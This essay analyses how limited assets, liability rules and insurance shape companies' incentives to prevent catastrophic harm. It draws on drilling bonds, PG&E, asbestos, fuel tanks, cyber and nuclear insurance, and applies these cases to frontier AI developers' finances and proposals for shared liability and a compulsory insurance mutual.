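In Shavell's basic model, a company minimises *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, if its assets *y* are smaller than the harm *h*, it minimises *x + p(x)y* instead. The poorer the company, the less it spends on care, and below a certain level of assets it takes no care.

A $30 million precaution that halves a 1% chance of a $10 billion accident reduces expected harm by $50 million. A company with $4 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so the precaution reduces its expected loss by only 0.5% of $4 billion, or $20 million, and the company declines it. The precaution would break even for a company with $6 billion in assets.

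A negligence rule lowers the break-even point to $3 billion, because a company that takes the precaution owes nothing. The company with $4 billion expects to lose $40 million without the precaution, so it spends the $30 million. Shavell assumed that care takes effort rather than money. MacMinn showed in *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) that if care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than negligence. Some of the money spent on care would otherwise have gone to victims, who are more likely to collect under strict liability. With a 1% chance of an accident, this effect makes the precaution only about 1% cheaper, so negligence still does better in this example.

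Neither rule stops a company with few assets from taking on projects that are too dangerous. Take the project from the first section, which earns $60 million before the cost of care and accidents. Under strict liability, a company that could pay in full would drop it. The company with $4 billion skips the precaution and goes ahead, because it expects to lose only $40 million and make a profit of $20 million. The total expected harm is $100 million. The company also has little reason to buy insurance, since 60% of the premium on a full $10 billion policy would cover losses it would never have had to pay.

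Now suppose the accident would do $1 trillion of harm. Halving a 1% risk of it is worth $5 billion to society but at most $1 billion to a company worth $200 billion, so the company would refuse a precaution that costs $2 billion.

At this scale it matters little whether a court measures the harm correctly, because even if the court undercounts it by 30%, the $700 billion award still takes everything the company has. The chance of losing in court still matters, because a company with an 80% chance of losing would value the precaution at only $800 million. A court can't correct for that by multiplying damages by 1/*q*, because the company has nothing more to lose. Weil proposes charging for such risks through punitive damages in near misses, while the company can still pay.

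### Small companies in dangerous industries

If Shavell is right, dangerous work should attract companies with few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, looked for this pattern by comparing American industries by their workers' exposure to cancer-causing substances. Between 1967 and 1980, as lawsuits over slow-developing diseases were becoming more common, the number of small companies grew more in the hazardous industries. They estimated that attempts to avoid liability had raised the number of small corporations in the country by about 20%, and argued that large companies were leaving the risky work to small ones. But hazardous industries may have attracted small companies for other reasons, and the study did not measure whether the small companies were less careful.

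A change in Texas law allowed a better test. Oil and gas wells that run dry can pollute groundwater if they aren't plugged, and drillers that went bankrupt left that job to the state. In 2001 Texas began requiring drillers to post a bond, which is a promise by an insurer or bank to pay if the driller does not. Insurers charged more to drillers with poor safety records or too little money to clean up after themselves, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the research.

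Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, compared how small and large drillers responded to the bond requirement. Drillers had to comply when their licences came up for renewal, so he could also compare those that already needed a bond with those that did not yet need one. In an earlier version of the paper, he estimated that the requirement immediately drove about 6% of producers out of business. Most were small, and they tended to have poor environmental records. Among the smallest 80% of the remaining producers, oil production fell by about 4%. Small companies' environmental performance improved substantially, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records.

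This is strong evidence that some drillers had been profitable only because they could leave others to pay for the damage. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from putting money at stake and how much from the insurers' scrutiny. The companies were also tiny, and the harm was frequent and cost little by mass tort standards.

Dangerous assets can reach poor companies even if nobody plans it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-value oil and gas wells are especially likely to pass to low-value companies. The wells produce about as much after the sale as before, but the new owners are less likely to plug them.

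### PG&E and the Camp Fire

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the main utility in northern California, was far larger than any of these drillers. In November 2018, a worn, nearly century-old hook broke on one of its transmission lines. The resulting Camp Fire killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. California makes utilities pay for property that their equipment burns, even if they were not careless.

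PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, saying it might owe more than $30 billion for fires in 2017 and 2018. Its shares had been worth about $25 billion just before the Camp Fire, and it had $1.4 billion of insurance for that fire. It eventually agreed to pay $25.5 billion. Of this, $11 billion went to insurers that had already paid their customers, and to investors who had bought the insurers' claims. Local governments got $1 billion, and a trust for fire victims got $13.5 billion.

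PG&E provided half of the trust's funding in its own shares, so the victims' compensation depended on the success of the company that had burned their homes. PG&E had valued the shares at $6.75 billion, but they were worth much less when it left bankruptcy in July 2020. The trust sold them gradually as the price recovered, and by 2024 it had paid victims around 70% of the value of their approved claims. PG&E's lenders lost little, and its old shareholders kept part of the company.

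The case shows how victims can go without full compensation even when the company is large and still in business. It is weaker evidence that limited assets made PG&E careless. The company was worth almost as much as it expected to owe, so its shareholders stood to bear most of the cost of the harm, and a new hook would have cost very little. PG&E was also on criminal probation for a 2010 gas explosion that killed eight people. Its managers may have expected to pass the cost of fires on to customers, or they may not have known the line's condition.

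### What frontier developers own

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI, asked whether AI developers could pay a sudden $20 billion liability. He took that to be about the most insurers would cover for one company. He found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could easily absorb the loss, since each had hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. For OpenAI and for Anthropic, which was then valued at about $60 billion, the answer depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster.

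Anthropic has become much richer since then. The prospectus it filed in October 2026 showed $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the money on hand at $131 billion. Its November stock market listing raised another $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026), though existing shareholders may have received part of it. Anthropic could now pay $20 billion from its cash.

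OpenAI's position is less clear. Investors reportedly valued it at $1.25 trillion in November (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), and it plans to list its shares in 2027 (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*). But in July it expected to spend $278 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030 (Stan 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). It would still depend on investors for the money to pay a very large judgment.

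Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it holds. Tully counts $630 billion in contracts for computing power, and Anthropic cannot cancel $441 billion (70%) of that. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives at least $475 billion for cloud services and up to $750 billion with leased chips. Anthropic spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment in the first half of 2026, because the cloud companies own the data centres. OpenAI also owns little equipment. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that it spent $46 million on equipment in a quarter.

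Victims could therefore collect from the cash, but not from the data centres. Suppose a developer holds $200 billion in cash, has promised cloud companies $400 billion and does $100 billion of harm. If it stays in business, it can pay the victims in full. But most of its customers can leave at short notice, and a disaster might drive them away. If the developer then went bankrupt, it could abandon the cloud contracts, but the cloud companies would claim for their losses. Ordinary creditors share what is left in proportion to their claims. If the cloud companies could resell none of the capacity, the $200 billion would have to cover $500 billion in claims, and the victims would receive $40 billion. If they resold three-quarters of it, the cash would cover every claim.

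The model weights and the staff's knowledge would be harder to turn into money. Staff can leave at any time, and California law does not let employers stop them from joining a competitor. The weights might fetch a high price, but a bankruptcy court would be selling a model that had just caused a disaster, possibly to the highest bidder, and a government might reasonably forbid the sale.

### What the owners could lose

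Victims can collect only what the company has, but bankruptcy can also cost shareholders the future profits they expected, which make up most of an AI developer's value. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) gives Anthropic's value at the offer price. Trout criticises the standard model for ignoring future profits. The table below includes them by treating a company's whole market value as the most it can lose. It assumes strict liability and certain, immediate payment. The largest harm is the estimated cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States, which *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) uses as a reference point.

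| Harm | Value to society of halving a 1% risk | Value to a company worth $4 billion | Value to a company worth $200 billion | Value to a company worth $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $50 million | $20 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $20 million | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| $16 trillion | $80 billion | $20 million | $1 billion | $7.5 billion |

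On these assumptions, rising share prices have given Anthropic's owners a reason to prevent even a $1 trillion accident. The owners would still have less than a tenth of the right incentive to prevent a $16 trillion one. But share prices can fall, and the owners have as much to lose as the table suggests only if they expect investors to keep valuing the company so highly. A disaster might also destroy much of that value whether or not anyone sued, and the fear of lawsuits would then add little to the owners' incentive.

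Control of a company can be separate from a financial stake in it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives its founders 50.1% of most shareholder votes but no right to profits, though they could still lose the value of their ordinary shares. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects, so its directors may spend more on safety than fear of damages would justify.

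Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. He expects the race for market share to distort their decisions more. Anthropic's cash has since passed $80 billion, but nobody has measured whether that made the company more careful.

### Subsidiaries, start-ups and released weights

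Trout counts all of Alphabet's assets as available to pay for harm done by its AI. This is correct if Alphabet itself is liable, but if only a subsidiary is liable, limited liability would usually protect Alphabet's other assets. A rich parent company can therefore have a weaker incentive to prevent harm than an independent developer such as Anthropic, which has no parent and holds its cash in the company that builds the models.

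Among AI companies, start-ups are the most like the Texas drillers. A company worth $1 billion would save only $5 million by taking the $30 million precaution, whether the accident would do $10 billion of harm or $1 trillion. Few start-ups can afford to train the most capable models, but the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls over time, so companies that could pay for almost none of the harm will later be able to create some dangers that only rich companies can create today.

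Someone who misuses a model with published weights may have no money, so the developer is often the victims' only hope of compensation. The developer may be as rich as Meta or as small as a start-up, and it cannot withdraw the model once people have copied it. If it is based abroad, victims may be unable to collect damages awarded by an American court unless the developer has assets in the United States or a foreign court enforces the judgment.

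### When nobody could sue

Human extinction would leave nobody to bring a claim, so even an infinitely rich developer would owe nothing. Its owners would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful, but they bear only a tiny share of the loss. If an owner values his own life at $10 million, the figure regulators use, a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction costs him $10,000. At the same value per life, that risk costs everyone alive a total of $80 trillion. Even if the owner valued his life a thousand times as highly, the risk would cost him only $10 million.

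Competition weakens even this reason. Friedman quotes Musk, who said he had held back on AI and humanoid robots until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". A developer who believes a rival will take the same risk gains little safety by stopping.

Trout accepts that nobody can insure against extinction, but expects that precautions against smaller catastrophes would also reduce the risk of the largest ones. This seems likely for some precautions, such as protecting model weights from theft, but less likely when the risk comes from a fault that appears only in systems more capable than any that have yet caused an accident.

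After a smaller catastrophe, the government could take away the right to sue. Eleven days after the September 11, 2001 attacks, Congress limited the airlines' liability to the insurance they carried. It also created a public fund, which paid about $7 billion to injured people and bereaved families who gave up the right to sue the airlines. An AI developer as important to the economy as the airlines could hope for similar treatment.

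### Making developers pay for one another

Friedman proposes shared residual liability for frontier AI developers. The developer that caused a catastrophe would normally pay until it had nothing left, and the rest of the industry would cover the remainder. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, using a formula based on measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. He takes the idea from the state guaranty funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails.

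Suppose five equally risky developers are worth $200 billion each, and one of them does $1 trillion of harm. It loses its $200 billion, and the other four pay $200 billion each. Halving a 1% risk of such harm at one developer is then worth $1 billion to each of the five, or $5 billion together, which equals its value to society. No developer would pay for a $2 billion precaution alone, but all five would gain if each contributed $400 million.

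The developer that causes the harm has no more to lose than before, so the scheme works only if the other developers can influence it. They would have to find out how dangerous its models are, agree on what it should do and stop each other from leaving the costs to the rest. Five companies might manage this. Friedman expects them to share safety tools, agree on standards and audits, and set up a joint insurer, as large American law firms have done. He would exempt such agreements from antitrust law if necessary.

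Experience with guaranty funds is not encouraging. Lee, Mayers and Smith (1997), in *Guaranty Funds and Risk-Taking*, found that American insurers' investments became riskier after states created these funds, mainly at insurers owned by shareholders. Any extra monitoring by competitors was evidently too weak to prevent this. The comparison may be too harsh on Friedman, because a guaranty fund also gives customers less reason to avoid a reckless insurer. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would never have chosen the developer, so there would be no such pressure from them to weaken. Requiring the responsible developer to lose everything first also keeps its own incentive to be careful as strong as before.

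California tried something similar after PG&E's bankruptcy. In 2019 it created a $21 billion fund to pay for fires started by its three largest private utilities, with the utilities and their customers each paying half. PG&E pays about 64% of the utilities' half. The state, not the other utilities, reviews each company's fire precautions. In 2025 the Eaton fire near Los Angeles threatened to use up the fund, and the legislature agreed to add $18 billion. The fund makes it more likely that victims will be paid, but it offers little evidence that companies will police one another.

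An AI catastrophe could also make every developer poorer at once, because investors might sell shares in all of them and governments might halt their models at the same time that the four surviving companies each had to find $200 billion. Even if all five companies gave up everything they were worth, 94% of the harm from a $16 trillion catastrophe would still be unpaid.

Friedman's formula would also need work. It bases each developer's share on computing power, model size and revenue, which measure how big the developer is, so a company that spent heavily on safety would pay as much as a careless one of the same size. A start-up worth $1 billion would pay very little towards other companies' disasters while exposing them to the cost of its own. Its larger competitors would have good reason to demand that it take care, but just as much reason to keep it out of the market.

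As Friedman acknowledges, the scheme also works only if a court first holds a developer liable. If victims cannot tell whose model was used in an attack, or the developer was not negligent, there is no unpaid judgment for the other developers to share.

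## Do insurers make the companies they cover safer?

An insurer can pay victims when the company that harmed them cannot, but insurance may also make the harm more likely. A company that has passed a loss to its insurer has less reason to prevent it. Helland and Tabarrok found this moral hazard among pilots who could still sue manufacturers. But an insurer that has to pay for accidents also has a reason to prevent them. It can charge careless customers more, set conditions, send inspectors or refuse cover. Trout calls the result of this pressure the regulatory effect of insurance, and argues that insurance makes a company safer only where the pressure outweighs the moral hazard.

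### When a premium rewards care

In the earlier example, a $30 million precaution halves a 1% chance of a $10 billion accident. An insurer that covers the whole loss expects to pay $100 million without the precaution and $50 million with it. If it charges what it expects to pay and can check that the company took the precaution, the premium falls by $50 million and the company spends the $30 million. If it charges every customer the same, the precaution doesn't lower the company's premium, and the company skips it. If the premium reflects the precaution but the policy pays at most $2 billion, the premium falls by only $10 million, and the rest of the company's incentive depends on how much of the other $8 billion it could pay itself.

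The table shows how much the precaution saves three companies, assuming strict liability and certain, immediate payment.

| Insurance | Company that could pay $10 billion | Company with $4 billion | Company with almost no assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $20 million | $0 |
| Full cover, premium priced to the risk | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Full cover, flat premium | $0 | $0 | $0 |
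| First $2 billion, premium priced to the risk | $50 million | $30 million | $10 million |
| First $2 billion, flat premium | $40 million | $20 million | $0 |

Insurance never improves the incentive to take precautions for a company that could pay its liabilities in full, and it can eliminate that incentive. For the company with $4 billion, a $2 billion policy priced to the risk raises the saving from taking the precaution to exactly what the precaution costs. The Texas drilling bonds worked on small companies in much the same way.

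Besides setting premiums, insurers can leave the customer to pay the first part of any loss, or make cover conditional on particular safeguards. Some pay for safety research, and Trout notes that insurers lobbied the American government to require airbags. But an insurer can also cut its costs by helping customers avoid paying for accidents that still happen. Competition also weakens the incentive to make customers safer, because after one insurer spends money on a customer's safety, a rival can offer that customer a lower premium the next year.

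Trout therefore expects the most effort from specialised insurers, insurers without competitors, and mutuals, which are owned by their customers. People in the industry also told him that policies above roughly $100 million get far more attention than small ones.

### Asbestos and pollution

Liability insurers covered asbestos manufacturers for decades without making them protect their workers or customers. In 1918 Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the insurer Prudential, reported that American and Canadian life insurers generally refused to cover asbestos workers because of the danger to their health. A life insurer paid whenever a worker it covered died young, but a liability insurer paid only if somebody sued the manufacturer and won, which rarely happened before the 1970s.

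The delay also made the policies hard to price. Many covered any injury that occurred while the policy was in force, however late the victim sued, so an insurer could be paying claims in 1985 on a policy it sold in 1955. Trout explains that insurers' usual tools fail against such a risk. A premium increase after a claim comes decades too late to change what the insured company did, and that company may no longer exist. The manager who sets the price may also charge too little, win the business and leave the losses to a successor.

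When the claims arrived, manufacturers and insurers sued each other over which policies applied. If a worker breathed in asbestos from 1950 to 1965 and fell ill in 1978, some courts applied the policies from the years of exposure and others applied the policy from the year the disease appeared. In *Keene v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981), a federal appeals court held that every policy in force from the first exposure to the illness applied, and that the manufacturer could pick one insurer to pay in full, up to that policy's limit. These disputes decided who would bear billions of dollars in losses, but most of the exposure was over by then.

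Insurers responded to pollution claims by withdrawing coverage. In the early 1970s the standard business liability policy began to exclude pollution unless the release was "sudden and accidental". Courts disagreed over whether years of slow leakage could qualify. In 1980 Congress made companies pay to clean up old waste sites, even if the dumping had been legal. Insurers then faced claims on policies they had sold long before. The standard policy introduced in 1986 excluded almost all pollution.

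Specialist pollution cover became scarce at about the same time, although federal rules required operators of hazardous waste landfills to carry it. Operators had to certify by a deadline in November 1985 that they had insurance and were monitoring the groundwater. About two-thirds of the country's roughly 1,500 hazardous waste landfills and similar sites lost their permission to operate. Some were probably leaking and needed to close, but a carefully run site could also lose its permission because no insurer was selling cover that year.

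Excluding a risk from insurance does not always weaken deterrence. A large chemical company without pollution cover loses the insurer's inspections, but it also has to pay for its own spills, which removes the moral hazard. Companies too poor to pay for their spills escape that cost.

### Underground fuel tanks

The clearest evidence that insurance can prevent accidents comes from petrol stations. Their underground tanks rust and leak fuel into the groundwater. In the late 1980s the US federal government began requiring owners to show that they could pay for a leak, typically up to $1 million. Many small owners couldn't afford to, and few insurers would cover them, so most states set up public funds to pay for the clean-up. The funds usually drew on a fuel tax or a flat fee, and charged the owner of a rusting steel tank no more than the owner of a new one.

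Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that fines and safety rules are not enough to prevent tank leaks, because small owners can go bankrupt instead of paying a fine and regulators cannot inspect every tank. An insurer that charges more for risky tanks gives owners a reason to replace them before they leak.

In 1995, Michigan's public fund ran short of money and stopped covering new leaks. Station owners there had to turn to private insurers, while owners in nearby states could still rely on public funds. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared the states using 14 years of records on individual stations. It estimated that the switch cut leaks by more than 20%, preventing over 3,000 leaks in eight years and avoiding more than $400 million in clean-up costs and environmental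 damage. Owners facing higher premiums had closed or replaced the tanks most likely to leak.

This shows that owners respond when the price of cover depends on the risk. Because it compares private insurance with a badly designed public fund, it does not show that insured owners take more care than uninsured owners who could pay for their own leaks. Fuel tanks also suit risk-based pricing unusually well, because an insurer can learn a tank's age and material from a form, and thousands of leaks a year show which tanks are dangerous.

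Research on pollution insurance in general is mixed. Trout cites studies in which it prevented catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills, and others in which companies insured against frequent, minor pollution sometimes became less careful.

### Why cyber insurers did little for security

In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand insurance against cyberattacks. Officials hoped that insurers would reward good security with lower premiums, as fire insurers reward sprinklers. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025) that it did little to make computer systems safer.

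Insurers could not easily tell which customers were secure. Most relied on long questionnaires that asked, for instance, whether a company used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). A company could truthfully answer yes and still have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Insurers mostly set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so customers who improved their security saved little. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) adds that brokers and customers pressed insurers not to ask for more intrusive checks, and that insurers who insisted risked losing business to competitors.

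Insurers also lacked good evidence about which safeguards worked. Companies rarely had to report attacks other than breaches of personal data, and attackers changed their methods. The lawyers insurers supplied after an attack sometimes did not want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the victims' lawyers obtained the record. This deprived insurers of the data they needed to set prices. DuPont's lawyer had similarly taught employees to be careful about what they put in writing.

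Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* takes the opposite view, crediting nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers sometimes require it, so the two sides disagree partly about how much that one safeguard achieved. Neither has a comparison like Michigan's to show whether insured companies suffered fewer successful attacks.

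Trout thinks insurers have priced cyber risk fairly well overall. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet American cyber insurers' claims that year were only about 32% of their premiums. But the largest NotPetya claim came from the drug company Merck under its property insurance, so the attack tested cyber insurers less than Trout suggests. Insurers' profits are also weak evidence that they make customers safer, because an insurer can make money by charging the right amount on average without giving any customer a reason to improve.

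A surge in ransomware attacks, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment, later caught insurers by surprise. Trout blames the pandemic, when remote work made companies easier to attack. Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge to 2019 and 2020, which would mean it began before the pandemic. Insurers responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power comes closest of the industries in this record to the arrangement some people want for AI. In the 1950s, electricity companies would not build reactors without insurance, and insurers would not sell enough of it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required the companies to buy as much cover as insurers would offer, had the government cover losses above that, and limited the total liability. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with payments by the industry, and in 2024 it extended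 the scheme to 2065.

The limits now in force date from 2023 and 2024, and work as follows:

1. Each site with a large reactor carries $500 million of private liability insurance.
2. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country pays up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, this adds nearly $16 billion.
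3. Above a total of roughly $16.3 billion, nobody in the industry owes anything more. Congress has promised only to consider what else to do for the victims.

Suppose a company with one reactor could take a precaution that halves a 1% chance of a $10 billion accident. Insurers would pay the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors would owe $100 million per reactor. The precaution would save the company about $500,000 in expected payments to the scheme and perhaps $2.5 million in premiums, or $3 million in all. The owners of the other 94 reactors would save a total of $47 million. Competitors would therefore have almost all the financial incentive for the precaution, as they would under the shared liability that Friedman proposes for AI developers.

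Nuclear operators began to police one another only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and rates plants, and formed a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, to cover damage to their own plants. Fear of stricter regulation and of losing public support for nuclear power probably motivated them as much as the shared payments did.

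The liability insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, is a joint venture of many insurance companies. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants it covers, and charges more for those its inspectors rate as riskier. Trout reports that its ratings match the findings of the federal regulator and the institute fairly well. A 1981 study used premiums to calculate that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. The government's best-known estimate was once in 20,000 years. In 1992 the regulator reviewed the accidents that had actually happened, and the insurers' figure turned out to be closer.

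Insurers can evidently judge a rare risk well when they have money at stake and study it closely. It is harder to say that they made reactors safer, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also licenses every plant, keeps inspectors on site and can shut a plant down. Insurers also have not become much more willing to take on the risk. The $60 million of cover they offered in 1957 is worth more in today's money than the $500 million they offer now. The overall American limit is also low compared with the cost of the worst accidents. Japan's government puts the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at over $150 billion, more than nine times that limit.

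### The cover that AI developers have

Trout expects ordinary business policies to pay for most of the accidents AI has caused so far, such as a chatbot giving a customer false information. Few of these policies mention AI, so insurers could dispute such claims, but courts usually read unclear wording in the policyholder's favour. Since 2025, more insurers have begun to remove this uncertainty by writing AI exclusions into their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the American industry, prepared exclusions for generative AI in late 2025. By April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damages, according to a report cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

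CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that insurers are regulating AI by withdrawing cover instead of setting standards. The pollution exclusions had a similar effect. When insurers exclude AI, large companies bear the risk themselves, and some small ones may avoid AI or use it without cover. Excluding every use of AI does not reward the companies that use it carefully.

Policies already left out most catastrophes. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure such as the power grid. A policy's limit for a single incident is also usually well below its total limit.

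AI developers hold little insurance for their size. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits. Even if OpenAI's insurer priced the policy exactly to the risk, halving a 1% chance of a $10 billion accident would cut the premium by only $1.5 million, because the insurer would pay at most $300 million.

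A federal judge approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with copyright owners in July 2026 (Brittain 2026, *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit*). Insurance did not pay the whole sum (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Copyright claims are a poor guide to accidents, since they concern how the company obtained its training data, but they show that a large AI claim can exceed a company's insurance.

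In the prospectus it published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what any one insurer, or "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also said that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Companies fill prospectuses with warnings to keep shareholders from later claiming they were misled, so the passage is not an estimate of the risk. But it is consistent with what Trout heard from insurers.

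### How much insurers could cover

The largest single policies Trout found, for airlines and nuclear operators, pay out a few billion dollars, so a company would have to combine policies to reach the $20 billion he used to test developers' finances. A $1 trillion AI catastrophe would use up nearly all the spare capital of American property and liability insurers, which totals about $1.1 trillion and also has to support their cover for hurricanes, car crashes and everything else.

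Much less cover is available for AI. From his conversations with insurers, Trout thinks a few might sell a frontier developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the policy's limit. He expects that nobody would sell much more than $500 million, which would cost $30 million to $50 million a year at those rates. If the annual chance of a disaster were 1%, a fair price would be $5 million, so insurers either think the risk is much higher or charge much more because they don't know what it is.

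Insurers tend to do worst with dangers they have not thought of. Before the September 11 attacks, they included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. They then excluded terrorism or raised prices sharply, and Chicago's O'Hare airport had to pay more than 275 times as much for the same amount of cover. In the pandemic, life insurers coped fairly well because they had long planned for epidemics, but insurers covering businesses against interruption had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Trout concludes that insurers price a danger reasonably well once they know it exists, even if they are unsure how likely it is. If so, AI catastrophes might be easier to insure than terrorism was in 2000, because people already discuss them widely, except for the kinds that nobody has imagined.

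### A compulsory mutual for frontier developers

Since insurers will not sell the cover, Trout wants the government to make developers buy it. Money is only one of his reasons. He also thinks frontier developers neglect catastrophic risk because they are racing for market share, their founders tend to be overconfident, and any one company's safety research also benefits its competitors. An insurer that covered all of them would see the whole industry's risk and could pay for research on everyone's behalf.

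He opposes the obvious kind of mandate, which would require many AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Insurers would compete for the business, exclude catastrophes and wait for claims to learn what to charge. The largest companies would buy cover from their own captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent, so nobody outside the company would have money at stake.

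The mandate Trout prefers would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and only to specific catastrophic risks. Each developer would need at least $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a high financial rating, and could not use its own captive insurer. The policy could not exclude attacks on infrastructure or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. Ordinary insurers would not offer such policies, so Trout suggests that the government encourage the developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make the insurance industry set up a joint venture like American Nuclear Insurers if they do not. A joint venture would charge more than a mutual. In a mutual, engineers from the member companies could spend time working as assessors, and any surplus would go back to the members.

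Developers could afford a $2 billion policy. Even at a premium of 10%, it would cost $200 million a year. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

The premium on a $2 billion policy would give developers little incentive to take care. Halving a 1% risk of an accident would reduce a fair premium by $10 million, whether the accident would do $10 billion of harm or $1 trillion. Developers with more than $100 billion in cash would already have far more of their own money at risk, so for them any safety benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections, conditions and research.

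### Objections to the mandate

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which helps insurers price AI risk and would benefit from a larger market. He and two of its founders, Dattani and Kvist, also make a shorter case for the idea in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, where they disclose their ties to the company. He says in his longer article that AIUC did not fund the research. Under the mandate he favours, a mutual or a joint venture of large insurers would provide the insurance, not a start-up like AIUC, though either might hire AIUC.

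Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat the failures of cyber insurers. Developers seldom have to disclose incidents, and victims may never learn that AI was involved. Experts disagree about which safeguards work, and few of them work for insurers. If insurers set premiums by a developer's size, careful developers would pay as much as careless ones of the same size, as happened with cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff want the government to require tests, audits and incident reports rather than rely on insurers, though they admit that regulators face many of the same difficulties.

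Trout replies that an insurer can be useful without measuring each developer's risk exactly. It can require particular protections as a condition of cover. A premium that rises with the scale of a developer's operations would also make rapid expansion more expensive, even if it did not make each model safer. Under his mandate, developers could not escape a demanding insurer by moving to a more relaxed one. Switching insurers this way was a large part of the trouble with cyber insurance. The mandate does not address the shortage of data, but reporting rules of the kind Schwarcz and Wolff want would help insurers as much as regulators.

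A mutual may also demand too little of the companies it insures, because they own it. A developer worth $200 billion would refuse the $2 billion precaution against a $1 trillion accident, because it would save the developer only $1 billion. It would save the mutual $10 million, so the members would have no financial reason to require it unless they feared that a disaster at one company would ruin them all. An insurer owned by outsiders could demand the precaution, since it would not be paying for it and the developer could not legally operate without cover. That power would need limits, because the insurer could also demand precautions that were not worth their cost. Sacks complained that an antitrust waiver would let competitors form a cartel, and companies that agreed on safety conditions through a mutual might face the same complaint.

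Insurers' effect on safety also depends on the liability rule. In negligence cases, courts often judge a company by what the rest of its industry does. An insurer that covered every frontier developer could then reduce its payouts by keeping the industry's standards low, and might avoid research that would raise them. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which the insurer pays for an accident however common the developer's practices were. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because of its effect on companies that might go bankrupt. A government that wanted both insurance and negligence would have to base the safety standard on something other than industry practice.

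More money could come from investors outside the insurance industry. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer pays them interest. If a disaster meets the bond's conditions, the investors' money goes towards the losses. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends. The interest rate would give a rough public estimate of the danger, but investors holding small stakes would have little reason to inspect a developer's laboratories.

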